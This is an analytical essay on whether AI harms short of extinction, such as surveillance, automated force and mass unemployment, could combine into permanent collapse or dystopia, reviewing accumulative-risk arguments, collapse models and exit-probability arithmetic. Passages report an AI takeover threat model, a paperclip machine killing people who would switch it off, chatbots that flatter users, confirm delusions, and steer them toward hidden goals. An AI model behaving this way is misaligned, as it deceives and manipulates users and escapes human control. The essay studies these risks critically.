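# How AI harms short of extinction could combine into a permanent civilizational failure

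## What makes an outcome unrecoverable when humanity survives

An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential while people survive. The survivable kind has two main forms. In an unrecoverable collapse, complex society breaks down and the survivors never rebuild it. In an unrecoverable dystopia, society keeps functioning under a very bad order that never ends or reforms. AI could contribute to both through harms well short of extinction: mass surveillance, violence carried out by machines, and economic disruption from mass unemployment. Societies have recovered from disasters and outlived tyrants before, but these harms in combination might take away the means by which they did so.

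### Two ways to lose a future

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) stated an early version of the idea in *Existential Risks*, grouping human extinction with related hazards. His later definition, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) quote and then criticise in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, covers both the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) uses a shorter definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and excludes new dark ages, "terrible though they would be".

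Ord divides existential catastrophes by whether they permanently leave a world without humans, a world without civilization, or a world "with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form". In an interview with Andy Fitch, he described examples of the two that humanity survives. In one, a catastrophe wrecks both civilization and the environment, and people remain foragers forever. In the other, which he called "a world in chains", a totalitarian regime takes over the world and enslaves everybody else. Dystopias can also exist without a tyrant. An EA Forum entry on the concept reports that Ord further divides dystopias into those that none of the people living under them want, those that some want and enforce on the rest, and those that most or all of them want.

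Collapse and permanent dystopia work in nearly opposite ways. Collapse destroys a society's capacity to organise, while a permanent dystopia needs an unusual amount of that capacity, because someone or something must run the police, feed the enforcers and repair the equipment for as long as the order lasts. A harm that makes one more likely may therefore make the other less likely. A failing power grid raises the risk of collapse but also shuts down surveillance cameras. Machine police make revolt harder, but might also hold together a state that riots would have broken. Mass loss of work could lead to disorder if the state cannot support people without wages, or to subjection if it can and they have nothing left to bargain with. Simply adding up AI harms to estimate the risk of permanent failure would count some harms as raising the risk when they lower it.

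An existential catastrophe that humanity survives can still lead to extinction later. Cotton-Barratt and Ord describe a regime that takes over the world, uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion, and lasts thousands of years, until a supervolcano stops agriculture for decades and kills everyone. They place the existential catastrophe at the takeover rather than the eruption, because after the takeover extinction was only a matter of time.

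### Severe, long-lasting and permanent

Humanity could recover from a disaster that kills billions but ends within a decade, or from one that depresses societies for centuries. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026), a failure-mode analysis, traces pathways from an initial failure to an end state and identifies which barrier would have to fail at each step. It points out that two catastrophes with similar losses could lead to very different futures if one leaves knowledge, coordination and the capacity to rebuild, and the other removes them for good. Failure to recover by a particular date doesn't prove that the damage is permanent. To show that, one has to explain why recovery would stay out of reach.

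Besides extinction and irreversible collapse, they define another end state, permanent human disempowerment, in which humanity has lost meaningful influence over civilization's long-term direction and has no realistic means of restoring it. Neither dependence on machines nor a temporary loss of control is enough to meet this definition. If a ministry lets software decide every benefit claim, but officials can still overrule the software, replace it or change its rules, the second condition is not met. They look most closely at a slow route to disempowerment, in which institutions hand over one decision after another, each for a sensible reason. Together, these handovers weaken the bodies through which people contest decisions and revise objectives, and people could keep formal authority after losing real influence.

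Sienicki and Sienicki also supply a piece of bookkeeping that guards against a common omission. Let C be an AI-mediated catastrophe on the scale of civilization, E the event that humanity reaches any of the three permanent end states, and Q the chance of avoiding all three once C has happened. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C).

The last term covers the gradual cases, in which there is no visible disaster. Leaving it out amounts to assuming they cannot happen. The formula is an identity rather than a forecast, and its terms are not assigned numerical values.

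The test is imprecise because the paper sets no threshold for "realistic", so two people could agree on every fact about a regime and still disagree about whether it passes. Disempowerment also overlaps only partly with unrecoverable dystopia. A healthy, prosperous population could meet both parts of the test, and whether its condition is very bad depends partly on how much one values self-government. Still, the second part of the test rightly requires showing that people could not regain their influence. That is harder than showing they could lose it, which is the focus of most arguments about AI and tyranny.

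It is also unclear whether a loss counts as permanent when some chance of recovery remains. Suppose a totalitarian regime takes over the whole Earth and leaves humanity a slight chance of escaping. Cotton-Barratt and Ord observe that Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe works badly in this case. It seems wrong to deny that the takeover is an existential catastrophe, since it is exactly the kind of event to avoid, but odd to call it one if humanity later escapes. They propose defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, meaning the value of possible futures weighted by their probabilities. On that definition, if the takeover is followed years later by an event that ends all hope of escape, both events are existential catastrophes because each causes such a loss.

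In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) surveys such definitions and accepts that "a large fraction" is vague, since both 50% and 90% would qualify. Her most useful example here is "Secret lock-in", in which an AI-backed dictatorship takes over the world permanently, but only its inner core knows that it is permanent. Everyone else organises resistance and rationally goes on hoping forever. Conversely, people who despair of a regime ever ending may be living in its last year. People living under a regime cannot observe whether it is permanent, but they can try to estimate how likely it is to end.

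### The arithmetic of exit

The annual exit probability, p, is the chance that a regime or condition ends in a given year. If p stays constant, the chance of lasting n years is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the average duration is 1/p years. Small differences in p therefore lead to large differences in the chance of lasting for many years.

| Annual exit probability | Average duration | Chance of lasting 50 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
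|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 years | 8% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 1% | 100 years | 61% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 95% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 99.5% | 90% | 37% |

A regime with a 5% chance of ending each year and one with a 0.1% chance may look alike to someone who lives under either for ten years. But over a thousand years at those rates, the first is almost certain to end, while the second has about a 37% chance of lasting.

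A regime with any constant yearly probability of ending will almost certainly end eventually, so every row of the table falls toward zero over time. For a regime to have a real chance of lasting forever, that probability has to keep falling fast, which means most of the opportunity to escape comes early. If it starts at 0.1% and halves every century, because the regime learns or its opponents forget how to oppose it, the regime has about an 82% chance of lasting forever. If it starts at 5%, the chance drops to about 1 in 26,000, because the regime almost certainly falls in its first centuries, before the improvement can help it.

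Real exit probabilities are not constant. They jump when a ruler dies or loses a war. The annual exit probability, p, is also unknown, and this uncertainty makes a very long tyranny more likely than the average value of p would suggest. Suppose a new regime is equally likely to have a p of 5% or 0.1%. Its chance of lasting 1,000 years is 18%, half the 37% chance it would have if p were known to be 0.1%. Averaging the two values of p first, to about 2.5%, would put that chance at practically zero. If the regime survives for fifty years, the estimated probability that it is the more durable kind should rise from 50% to about 93%.

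The few published guesses are hard to reconcile with all this. Writing on Econlib in 2008, the economist Bryan Caplan gave a 5% probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last a thousand or more, though he concedes that the figure involves guesswork. Even if such a government were certain to appear once, that figure would require a constant exit probability of about 0.3% a year. If it had only a one-in-four chance of appearing, the exit probability would have to be about 0.16%. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, published by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, estimates the risk at below 1%, using what it describes as a highly simplified calculation, because a regime would have to emerge, dominate much of the world and then entrench itself. Nobody has measured the exit probability on which the answer depends, and the uncertainty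 in either estimate is much larger than the difference between them.

### How bad regimes have ended

80,000 Hours attributes the fall of past totalitarian regimes to some mix of external competition, internal resistance and failed succession. A finer list of exit routes is more useful for thinking about AI, because different technologies bear on different items:

- revolt by the population;
- defection, when soldiers, police or officials refuse to carry out a ruler's orders, or the elite abandons him;
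- economic pressure, when the state cannot do without the work, taxes or trade that its conduct puts at risk;
- outside defeat;
- the death of a ruler.

Foreign armies ended Nazi Germany, Mussolini's Italy, the Japanese empire and the Khmer Rouge. Mao's death allowed Deng Xiaoping to loosen control over Chinese life and move towards a market economy. In an earlier Econlib piece (2005), Caplan asked whether the short lives of totalitarian regimes were inherent or accidental. Totalitarianism is horrible but temporary if its short life is inherent, but if past regimes fell by accident, a later ruler could study their failures and avoid them.

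The routes out of totalitarian rule also depend on one another. Caplan argued that succession is the key to how long a totalitarian state lasts, but that a state which shares the world with freer ones has to expose its future leaders to them, which demoralises those leaders. A totalitarian world government would therefore close two routes, since there would be no outside power to defeat it and no freer society to tempt its future leaders.

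AI could in principle counter every item on the list. Surveillance might expose a revolt while people are still discussing it. Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, cannot refuse an order out of conscience. Machines that do most of the work could free a ruler from needing workers, and a military lead could remove foreign rivals. 80,000 Hours suggests that an AI system could follow instructions to preserve a regime's goals long after the dictator's death. It also acknowledges that the same technologies could help opponents share information.

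Closing most of the exit routes does not make a regime permanent. Suppose that each of the five routes independently offers a 1% chance of exit a year, for a total of about 5%. A regime that closes four of them raises its chance of lasting fifty years from 8% to 61%, which is a calamity for the people living under it. But its chance of lasting a thousand years is still only 0.004%, because one route remains open. The question for each case, whether Hitler's Germany, North Korea, Xinjiang or the soldiers of 1989, is therefore which exit route AI would close and which would be left.

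A collapsed society recovers by rebuilding, since it has no ruler to overthrow. Whether the collapse is permanent therefore depends on how likely survivors are to rebuild in any given generation.

### Feedback, resilience and cascades

Whether several harms together do more damage than the sum of their separate effects depends on how a society responds to them. Resilience is a society's capacity to absorb a shock and return to working order. Sienicki and Sienicki tie it to the ability to organise resources, not merely to own them. A country that still has its engineers, spare parts and grain can fail if nobody can get them to the right place.

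Reinforcing feedback is a loop in which a change causes more of the same change. For example, when communications fail, repair crews cannot coordinate, so the communications stay down longer. Balancing feedback is a loop in which a change provokes a response that counters it, as when a food shortage raises prices, which draws in supplies from elsewhere. Most societies contain plenty of both, so an account of decline that includes only the reinforcing loops is incomplete.

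A cascade is a failure in one system that causes failures in the systems that depend on it. For example, communications depend on electricity, and logistics, finance and emergency services depend on communications. Backup supplies and manual procedures can stop a cascade, unless the original failure has disabled them too.

The three AI harms could form feedback loops of their own. Ord told his interviewer that mass unemployment from AI might raise existential risk indirectly, by straining nations and inviting radical ideologies. In a reinforcing loop, a frightened government might respond to the strain with surveillance and automated force. People who are easier to watch and coerce would have less power to demand a share of the new wealth, which would deepen the strain. In a balancing loop, unrest would instead frighten the government into paying people an income, and the unrest would subside.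 *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) favors the reinforcing kind, with an "accumulative" hypothesis that many lesser AI harms could weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it does not recover.

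## A 2040 scenario in which lesser AI harms add up to collapse

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, defends the accumulative hypothesis in a 2025 paper in *Philosophical Studies*. She argues against the habit of picturing an AI catastrophe as one abrupt event, usually a superintelligent system seizing control. She calls this view the decisive hypothesis. The standard example is Bostrom's thought experiment in which a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible takes over the world's resources and kills the people who might switch it off.

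Under the accumulative hypothesis, the final trigger could be quite modest because earlier disruptions would already have worn down society's resilience. Kasirzadeh compares the build-up to that of greenhouse gases, where many individually minor emissions add up to a large effect.

The two hypotheses are closer than their names suggest, because both can involve a slow buildup and a sudden end. Her accumulative scenario has a very sudden trigger, and the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that AI systems might accumulate power slowly and then destroy humanity all at once. The hypotheses differ in the state of society when the catastrophe strikes. A decisive event would be fatal even to a healthy society, whereas the trigger in an accumulative catastrophe would have been survivable some years earlier. If the accumulative hypothesis is right, similar shocks should do more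 lasting damage as the years pass.

### From a small fault to a failing system

Kasirzadeh borrows her method from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a connected whole affect one another. She describes four stages:

1. An initial disturbance, such as a software bug in one AI model.
2. Propagation, in which the effects travel along existing connections. A small trading error, for example, can set off a chain of automated responses in financial markets.
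3. Amplification. One system's faulty output becomes another's input, and errors grow as further systems build on them, or the disturbance travels round a loop and comes back larger.
4. A catastrophic transition, in which the system passes a threshold and a slight further push changes how all of it behaves. Her image is a glass that shatters under increasing pressure.

She applies this to three subsystems of the world. In the economic subsystem, AI takes over routine mental work, and the gains go mostly to people who already have the resources to adapt. In the political one, governments increase surveillance, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance, which weakens democratic institutions. In the military one, AI weapons alter the balance of power between states, and the new balance influences which technologies states develop next. Changes in each subsystem affect the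 other two.

### The perfect storm

The paper's main illustration is a thought experiment called "the perfect storm MISTER", named after the harms it combines: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement.

By 2040, AI runs city services, household devices and personal assistants, all of them connected. Fabricated images and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into homes through smart mirrors and refrigerators, and networks of hijacked devices attack power grids and communications. Small private laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Democracies watch their citizens much as dictatorships do, and people censor themselves. Nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 have disappeared, and few new ones have replaced them because AI systems even maintain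 themselves. Corporate resistance to taxation has kept a universal basic income from working. The richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into US-led and China-centred blocs.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at the same time. Billions of people lose electricity and essential services stop. Financial markets, which AI-driven manipulation had already destabilized, crash. Protests and riots follow, and years of disinformation have left people too distrustful to cooperate in restoring order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks begin to fail as well, because conditions have become so volatile. Governments are too busy with crises at home to organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, which may involve AI weapons under no legal constraint. (The engineered pathogens, oddly, play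 no further part.)

The steps in this thought experiment differ greatly in how much evidence supports them.

| Step in the scenario | What Kasirzadeh offers for it |
|---|---|
| Fakes and propaganda pollute public debate | Research on deepfakes and misinformation, but no measure of the point at which debate fails |
| AI makes biological weapons easier to develop | A drug company's 2022 study of toxic compounds resembling VX, which is a chemical weapon |
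| Democracies adopt intrusive surveillance | Documented cases, including phone hacking in Greece and the use of Pegasus spyware in Poland |
| Surveillance makes people censor themselves | Earlier legal scholarship and a 2024 study of Uganda and Zimbabwe |
| 40% of jobs disappear; 0.1% of people control 70% of wealth | Nothing: she stipulates both figures |
| Basic income fails | A 2016 World Economic Forum essay imagining life in 2030 |
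| One attack blacks out parts of three continents | Nothing: stipulated |
| Blackouts lead to crashes, riots and wars | General research on cascades, but nothing on this sequence |
| The collapse is irreversible | Nothing beyond the statement that the potential exists |

The evidence is strongest for the background harms and gets weaker as the crisis proceeds. Even some of the better-supported rows are slightly overstated. Kasirzadeh describes the 2024 study as documenting self-censorship across multiple societies, directly correlated with AI surveillance. Going by its title, the study is qualitative research in two countries, which can show that people feel watched and censor themselves but is a poor basis for claiming a correlation.

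A long chain of events is also less likely than it feels when told as a story. About five steps lead from the blackouts to the wars: the market crash, mass unrest, the failure of other AI systems, the breakdown of international cooperation, and escalation. If each had an 80% chance of following from the ones before it, the whole chain would happen only about a third of the time. Those percentages are illustrative, and other sequences could lead to the same outcome, so this is not an estimate of the total risk. But 80% is high for a step like the one from riots to a large war.

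### Disruption is easier to establish than permanence

Kasirzadeh considers two objections. The first is that earlier civilizations collapsed without humanity going extinct or losing the ability to recover. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected than any earlier civilization, so a failure in one region or sector can quickly have global effects. Her example is Covid-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains around the world.

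The objection was about recovery, but the reply is about how far and how fast damage spreads. Covid-19 is an awkward example for her to use, because the economies and supply chains it disrupted were largely working again within a few years.

A better reply is that earlier collapses were regional, so survivors had neighbours who could trade with them, teach them or move in, while a global collapse would leave none. This matters for recovery only if the collapse spares practically nowhere, and the attack in the scenario hits only three continents. Anyone making this argument would also have to explain why survivors could not rebuild over several centuries, using the books and scrap metal left from before the collapse.

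The scenario is an argument about P(C), the probability of a civilization-scale catastrophe in Sienicki and Sienicki's formula. It barely addresses Q, the chance of avoiding a permanent end state afterwards, but the result depends heavily on Q. If P(C) were 10% and Q were 99%, this route would add 0.1 percentage points to the probability of permanent failure. If Q were 50%, it would add 5 points. Kasirzadeh also mentions a weaker reading of her hypothesis, on which accumulated harms lead to a catastrophe that need not be existential. Her scenario supports that reading much better than the strong one.

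Bales (2025) makes a related but different argument for permanent failure in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*. He argues that AI harms could interact and together do much more damage than they would separately. His main mechanism, which is more specific than Kasirzadeh's, is that some harms use up society's capacity to deal with the others. Unemployment and inequality can cause conflict that weakens the state. Responding to one emergency takes money and staff away from the next, as happened in British hospitals during Covid-19. Rich people can buy protection from many of the harms, so those with the power to act have less reason to do so. Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what the problem is.

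Bales then describes three ways this could end in existential catastrophe: extreme concentration of power, a gradual handover of control to competing AI systems, and an AI takeover that a healthier society would have prevented. None of these is a collapse, since somebody or something ends up in charge in each. States also weaken in the first half of his argument, while extreme concentration of power requires strong ones. He suggests in a footnote that weak states might come first and open the way to authoritarian coups, after which the new rulers build strong states. This sequence is coherent and has historical parallels. He says concentrated power might destroy humanity's long-term potential if it persisted, but he leaves open whether it would. He claims only that the model is plausible enough to investigate. He deliberately concentrates on cases where harms make one another worse, and grants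 that a dramatic accident could instead prompt careful regulation.

### Could anyone measure the danger?

The second objection is that the accumulative model is too complex to help assess risk, because nobody may be able to track how small disruptions combine over decades. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is an advantage because it directs attention to what needs monitoring: thresholds, compounding effects and early signs of instability. She proposes a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share data, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system.

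The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh builds on Kasirzadeh's distinction, using financial crises as her model case of accumulated fragility. These crises happen when a trigger exposes weaknesses that many connected banks have built up unnoticed, not because of any single powerful bank. Central banks now run stress tests to estimate whether a bank could still meet its obligations after a sudden shock. Vredenburgh suggests that societies need something similar for AI, but says the methods have yet to be developed.

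Bank stress tests are an encouraging precedent, but they work because regulators know what to measure (capital and liquidity), have decided what level is too low, and can order a bank to raise it. Nobody has an equivalent for the resilience of a society. Kasirzadeh says that setting thresholds is outside the scope of her paper and that researchers still need to build and validate models of the feedback. Her reply is therefore a good argument for research, but it doesn't justify using the model to assess risk today.

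It is also hard to say what would count against the hypothesis. Her diagram of the accumulative path zigzags to allow for local recoveries within an overall decline, and its time axis has no units, so either a good or a bad decade would fit it. Tracking how long societies take to recover from similar shocks over many years would test the hypothesis, but the test would be slow.

### Opposition and repair

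In August 2026 Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticised gradual scenarios in general and Kasirzadeh's in particular in *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026). He objects that all the feedback in her scenario is reinforcing, so society slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". He thinks this is implausible because people interpret what is happening to them and organise. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over the use of AI. The workers whom AI displaces will often be skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than earlier machine-breakers were.

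Jedlička adds that countries will follow different paths. The European Union's social protections might absorb job losses that would cause unrest elsewhere, and the Chinese Communist Party can control the deployment of AI and public discussion of it. His "social singularity" is the point at which reactions to the expected arrival of very advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development, possibly before it arrives.

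He is right about the missing balancing feedback, although people in Kasirzadeh's account do resist. Their resistance only makes things worse, because protest against surveillance brings more surveillance and riots deepen the crisis. The zigzags in her diagram allow for recoveries, but she doesn't describe anything that would produce one.

A defender of the scenario could answer that opposition often fails. Cappelen and colleagues know of no good historical example of worries about labour unrest leading to a permanent ban on automation in any field. Such worries usually just delay automation, although New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol under a law inspired by fears of automation. They also doubt that unrest in one country would change policy in another, and a country that bans AI risks falling behind those that don't.

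Opposition may also come too late. Vredenburgh describes how decades of deregulation let banks run down their cash reserves, while any bank that ran short could borrow from another. The failures that might have led to stricter rules therefore didn't happen until the system was already fragile. Societies that depend on AI could likewise keep absorbing small failures without learning from them, until one occurred that they couldn't absorb.

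Jedlička concedes a good deal of this. He writes that a failed uprising may strengthen the existing order or even set a society's path permanently. He warns that past success in escaping technological traps may reflect survivorship bias, and accepts that a gradual scenario could unfold for a long time before unrest interrupted it. One of his own examples of social interpretation, a bank run that ruins a sound bank because customers expect it to fail, is a reinforcing loop, so public reaction could worsen a crisis as easily as stop one.

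These answers undermine the hope that protest would halt AI, but they give less support to the collapse scenario, which requires repairs to fail widely. Britain crushed the Luddites and kept the machines without collapsing. After a grid attack, the responses that would matter most are fairly routine. Engineers would isolate the damaged sections and restart the rest, central banks would lend to solvent banks, governments would pay people who had lost their wages, and hospitals would go back to paper. Kasirzadeh's scenario needs most of these responses to fail in most places for a long time. Jedlička, who is mainly interested in conflict, doesn't examine them either. Even Vredenburgh's model case ended in recovery and led to the stress tests that she recommends copying.

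### Looking for accumulation in chatbot use

Two papers from 2026 look for accumulating harm in everyday chatbot use, where researchers might be able to observe it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Several of the researchers, including the two lead authors, work or worked at Anthropic, which gave them access to data that outsiders rarely see.

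They looked for conversations that could leave a user with false beliefs, with value judgments that were not really the user's own, or with actions that went against the user's values. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The ratings came within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since "moderate" counts as agreeing with "severe".

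About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. Typically, the chatbot confirmed a user's belief in a conspiracy against them or told them they were a prophet. Users showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and of having acted against their own values in 0.018%, for example by sending a message the chatbot had written and regretting it. Users showed severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

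These rates are low, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that at 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would come to 76,000. The study could not directly observe harm accumulating, because the researchers could not follow a user from one conversation to the next.

The researchers also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe cases became more common over the period, especially from about June 2025. A shift towards riskier topics does not fully explain the rise, since rates also went up within those topics. But people who rate conversations are not typical users, and the kind of person who leaves ratings may have changed. The researchers do not attribute the trend to any one cause.

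The ratings also allow a partial test for reinforcing feedback. Users rated conversations with disempowering potential more favorably than average. If companies train chatbots on that approval, the chatbots could become more disempowering and win still more approval. The researchers tested this second step with a preference model, which predicts the responses people will like and helps to steer training. When they selected the responses it scored highest on 360 artificial prompts, the rate of disempowering answers changed little, so the second step did not appear, at least for that model.

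User approval also provided some balancing feedback. It fell well below average when users had acted against their values on the chatbot's advice, and often regretted it. It stayed above average when they had adopted a false belief, presumably because they did not know it was false. People can correct only the harms they notice, and Vredenburgh found much the same difficulty in banking.

In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (October 2026), a position paper with no new data, Li, Jiang and Liu argue that safety tests concentrate on dramatic events and single bad outputs, and so miss harms that depend on a history of use. They call this mistake trajectory neglect. They base their argument on research on social media. One study found that people who received approval for expressing moral outrage online expressed more of it later, though each post might have passed any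 check on its content. A chatbot could strengthen this feedback loop, because it can write each reply to fit the user's latest response and may remember what the user said last week.

Li and colleagues' worked example combines flattery, manipulation and loss of privacy. An agreeable chatbot encourages someone to come back and confide more. The system keeps what it learns and later uses it to steer that person towards a hidden goal. They acknowledge that existing studies do not establish the whole loop. They cite a three-week study which found that repeated conversations with a flattering AI affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with human company. They also cite a four-week randomised trial which found no significant effects from the types of chatbot use it assigned. People in that trial who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but they may have used it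 more because they were already doing badly.

Even a complete loop of this kind would involve only one person and one chatbot. Many more causal steps would have to follow before a society became unable to restart its power grid, and neither paper investigates them.

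## Models of collapse, and what real cascades did

Kasirzadeh describes her feedback loops in words and leaves modelling them to others. Researchers have modelled the collapse of societies on computers for more than fifty years, and their record gives some idea of what a model could establish about AI. Donella Meadows and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used the best-known model, World3, for *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a bestselling report commissioned by the Club of Rome, an international group concerned with humanity's long-term problems.

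### World3 and its standard run

World3 treats the world as a single economy with no separate countries. It tracks stocks, which are quantities that build up or run down over time: people, industrial capital (factories and machines), farmland, non-renewable resources and pollution. Equations determine how fast each stock changes, given the levels of the others. Two reinforcing loops drive growth. More people have more children, who later become parents, and more capital produces more output to invest in new capital. Limited farmland and resources slow growth. Pollution may take decades to damage health or harvests, and by then society may have grown well past what the environment can support. The modellers call this pattern overshoot and collapse.

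The "standard run" assumes that the world carries on as it did from 1900 to 1970. *Is Global Collapse Imminent?* (Turner, 2014) explains why the run ends in collapse. In the model, extracting resources takes only 5% of the world's capital while more than half of the original stock remains, but the share rises as the easy deposits run out, reaching 50% when 30% of the stock is left. Industry can then no longer replace its worn-out machinery. Output per person falls steeply from about 2015, and farms, schools and hospitals go short of supplies. Death rates rise from about 2020, and from about 2030 the population falls by around half a billion per decade.

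After the collapse in World3, average living standards are similar to those of the early 20th century. Billions of people would have died early, but the world of 1910 had universities, railways and a growing economy, so this is not yet an unrecoverable collapse. World3 has too little detail to show whether the survivors could rebuild without the resources that had already been used up.

### Fifty years of comparisons with data

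Turner (2008) compared World3's scenarios with data for 1970 to 2000. The standard run fitted well, but the scenarios that assumed extensive new technology or deliberate limits on growth did not. His 2014 update, with data to 2010, had the same result. Branderhorst (2020), who later published as Gaya Herrington, used a newer version of the model in a Harvard master's thesis, *Update to Limits to Growth*. But there the standard run fitted third best, behind a scenario with twice the resources, which leads to collapse from pollution, and one with very rapid technological progress, which leads to only a moderate decline.

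Branderhorst also found that for several variables the scenarios diverge significantly only after 2020. A good fit to earlier data is therefore poor evidence that a collapse will follow. It shows that World3 can reproduce several decades of growth, which a much simpler model could also do.

*Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2023) went further and adjusted the model's parameters to match about fifty years of data. This reduced the total error by 18%, and the new run still collapses from resource depletion, between 2024 and 2030. But the fit got worse for three of the eight variables: food, resources and human welfare. Some of the new parameter values are also hard to believe, evidently because the procedure fitted the data whether or not the values made sense. The delay before pollution takes effect rises from 20 years to more than 110, and the fraction of working-age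 people in the labour force comes out at 1.02, although it cannot exceed 1.

The predicted decline should be visible by now, but industrial output per person did not start to fall steeply in 2015. World manufacturing grew by 2.9% in 2024, according to UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, while population grew by about 1%. Gweder and Silungwe (2026), in *Global Industrial Production Picked Up in 2026Q1*, an International Monetary Fund brief, report a further rise of 0.5% in the first quarter of 2026. According to *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?*, a January 2026 blog post, the recalibrated version implied a significant slump by 2025, which does not appear in data on vehicle production. The period Nebel and colleagues gave for the collapse runs to 2030, so their prediction could still come true.

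World3's developers say the model is valid only up to the peak. It holds the relationships between its variables constant, but people in a collapsing economy would change how they work, trade and govern. On this view, the model cannot show whether a collapse would be permanent, because that depends on what happens after the peak.

### Prices, technology and the choice of assumptions

Economists objected from the start that World3 made responses to scarcity too weak. When copper becomes scarce, its price rises, so people use less of it, recycle more and look for substitutes. Turner replies that the modellers based their equations on how economies had responded to scarcity, so they didn't need to include prices explicitly.

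William Nordhaus, who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, made the objection precise in *Lethal Model 2* (Nordhaus, 1992). He built a much simpler model in which population growth and dwindling resources gradually reduce output per person, and then added two things that he said World3 left out: continuing technological progress and easy substitution between inputs. In his model, living standards keep rising as long as

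h > 0.2n + 0.1μ

where h is the yearly rate of technological progress, n is population growth and μ is the share of remaining resources used each year. With n at 1% and μ at 0.5%, progress has to exceed only 0.25% a year. Developed countries had historically managed 1% to 2%.

World3's defenders point out that most runs end in collapse whatever one assumes. Doubling the resources leads to a pollution crisis instead, and even the scenario with very rapid technological progress eventually declines. *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects* (2026) reports this defence, but also criticizes World3 for having thousands of parameters to validate. The agreement between runs is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they all share the same basic structure. Doubling a fixed stock of resources, for example, only postpones the problem if use keeps growing. Nordhaus remarked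 that nobody should be surprised when a model built only on assumptions that lead to collapse predicts collapse.

His own model doesn't prove that growth will continue, and he didn't claim that it did. It assumes that other inputs can always replace a scarce resource. He accepted that if a resource is essential and no technology removes the need for it, prices can signal the scarcity but cannot prevent it. His simulated society decays towards extinction if h is below the threshold, and its living standards rise forever if h is above it. The result depends on a number that has to be measured from data, which more computing cannot replace.

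### When networks depend on each other

World3 concerns slow decline over decades, but Kasirzadeh's scenario also needs a fast cascade. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010) showed how one could happen. Its example is a power network and a communications network. The power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need electricity.

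In the model, each node in one network depends on exactly one node in the other. A node works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main body of its own network. The cascade then proceeds as follows:

1. Some nodes in the power network fail at random, and their partners in the communications network fail with them.
2. The gaps break each network into pieces. Nodes cut off from the main piece stop working.
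3. Their partners in the other network stop too, which opens new gaps there.
4. The process repeats until no more nodes fail or nothing is left.

If the nodes of a single network have an average of four random links each, the network collapses only after losing 75% of them. If two such networks depend on each other, both collapse when about 39% of the nodes in one of them fail. The working part of a single network shrinks gradually to nothing as losses approach the limit, but in the interdependent pair about 31% of the nodes are still working just before the limit, and a slight further loss reduces that to zero.

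Contrary to the usual engineering advice, a few highly connected hubs make random failures more damaging in the interdependent pair, although they limit the damage in a single network. This is because a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network.

This supports Kasirzadeh's claim that tight connections can turn a survivable failure into a general one. But the model has no batteries, spare parts or manual controls. A follow-up with the same title, *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), also covers networks that depend on each other only partly, as real ones do. If the dependence is weak enough, the collapse becomes gradual again. Both versions assume that a failed node is never repaired, so they can show how far a failure spreads but not how long it lasts.

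### Simultaneous crises and a two-harm example

Researchers use the word "polycrisis" for crises in several global systems that cause or worsen one another. Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Global polycrisis*, say that a global crisis begins when a fast trigger combines with slow stresses and pushes a system out of its usual equilibrium. They describe three ways crises in different systems can become connected: the systems share a common stress, a crisis in one sets off a crisis in another, or the systems feed back on each other.

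Their account closely matches the structure of Kasirzadeh's "perfect storm", in which stress accumulates for years before a final trigger. But their account classifies crises and doesn't predict which combinations will become uncontrollable, which a small model can help with.

Let x be the level of unrest in a country and y the level of repression, each measured as the excess over normal. Left alone, each fades at rate r. Repression feeds unrest at rate a, and unrest feeds repression at rate b:

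dx/dt = ay − rx

dy/dt = bx − ry

Over time, x and y settle into the ratio √a to √b. Both then change at the rate √(ab) − r, so the harms die out if ab is less than r² and grow if it is greater.

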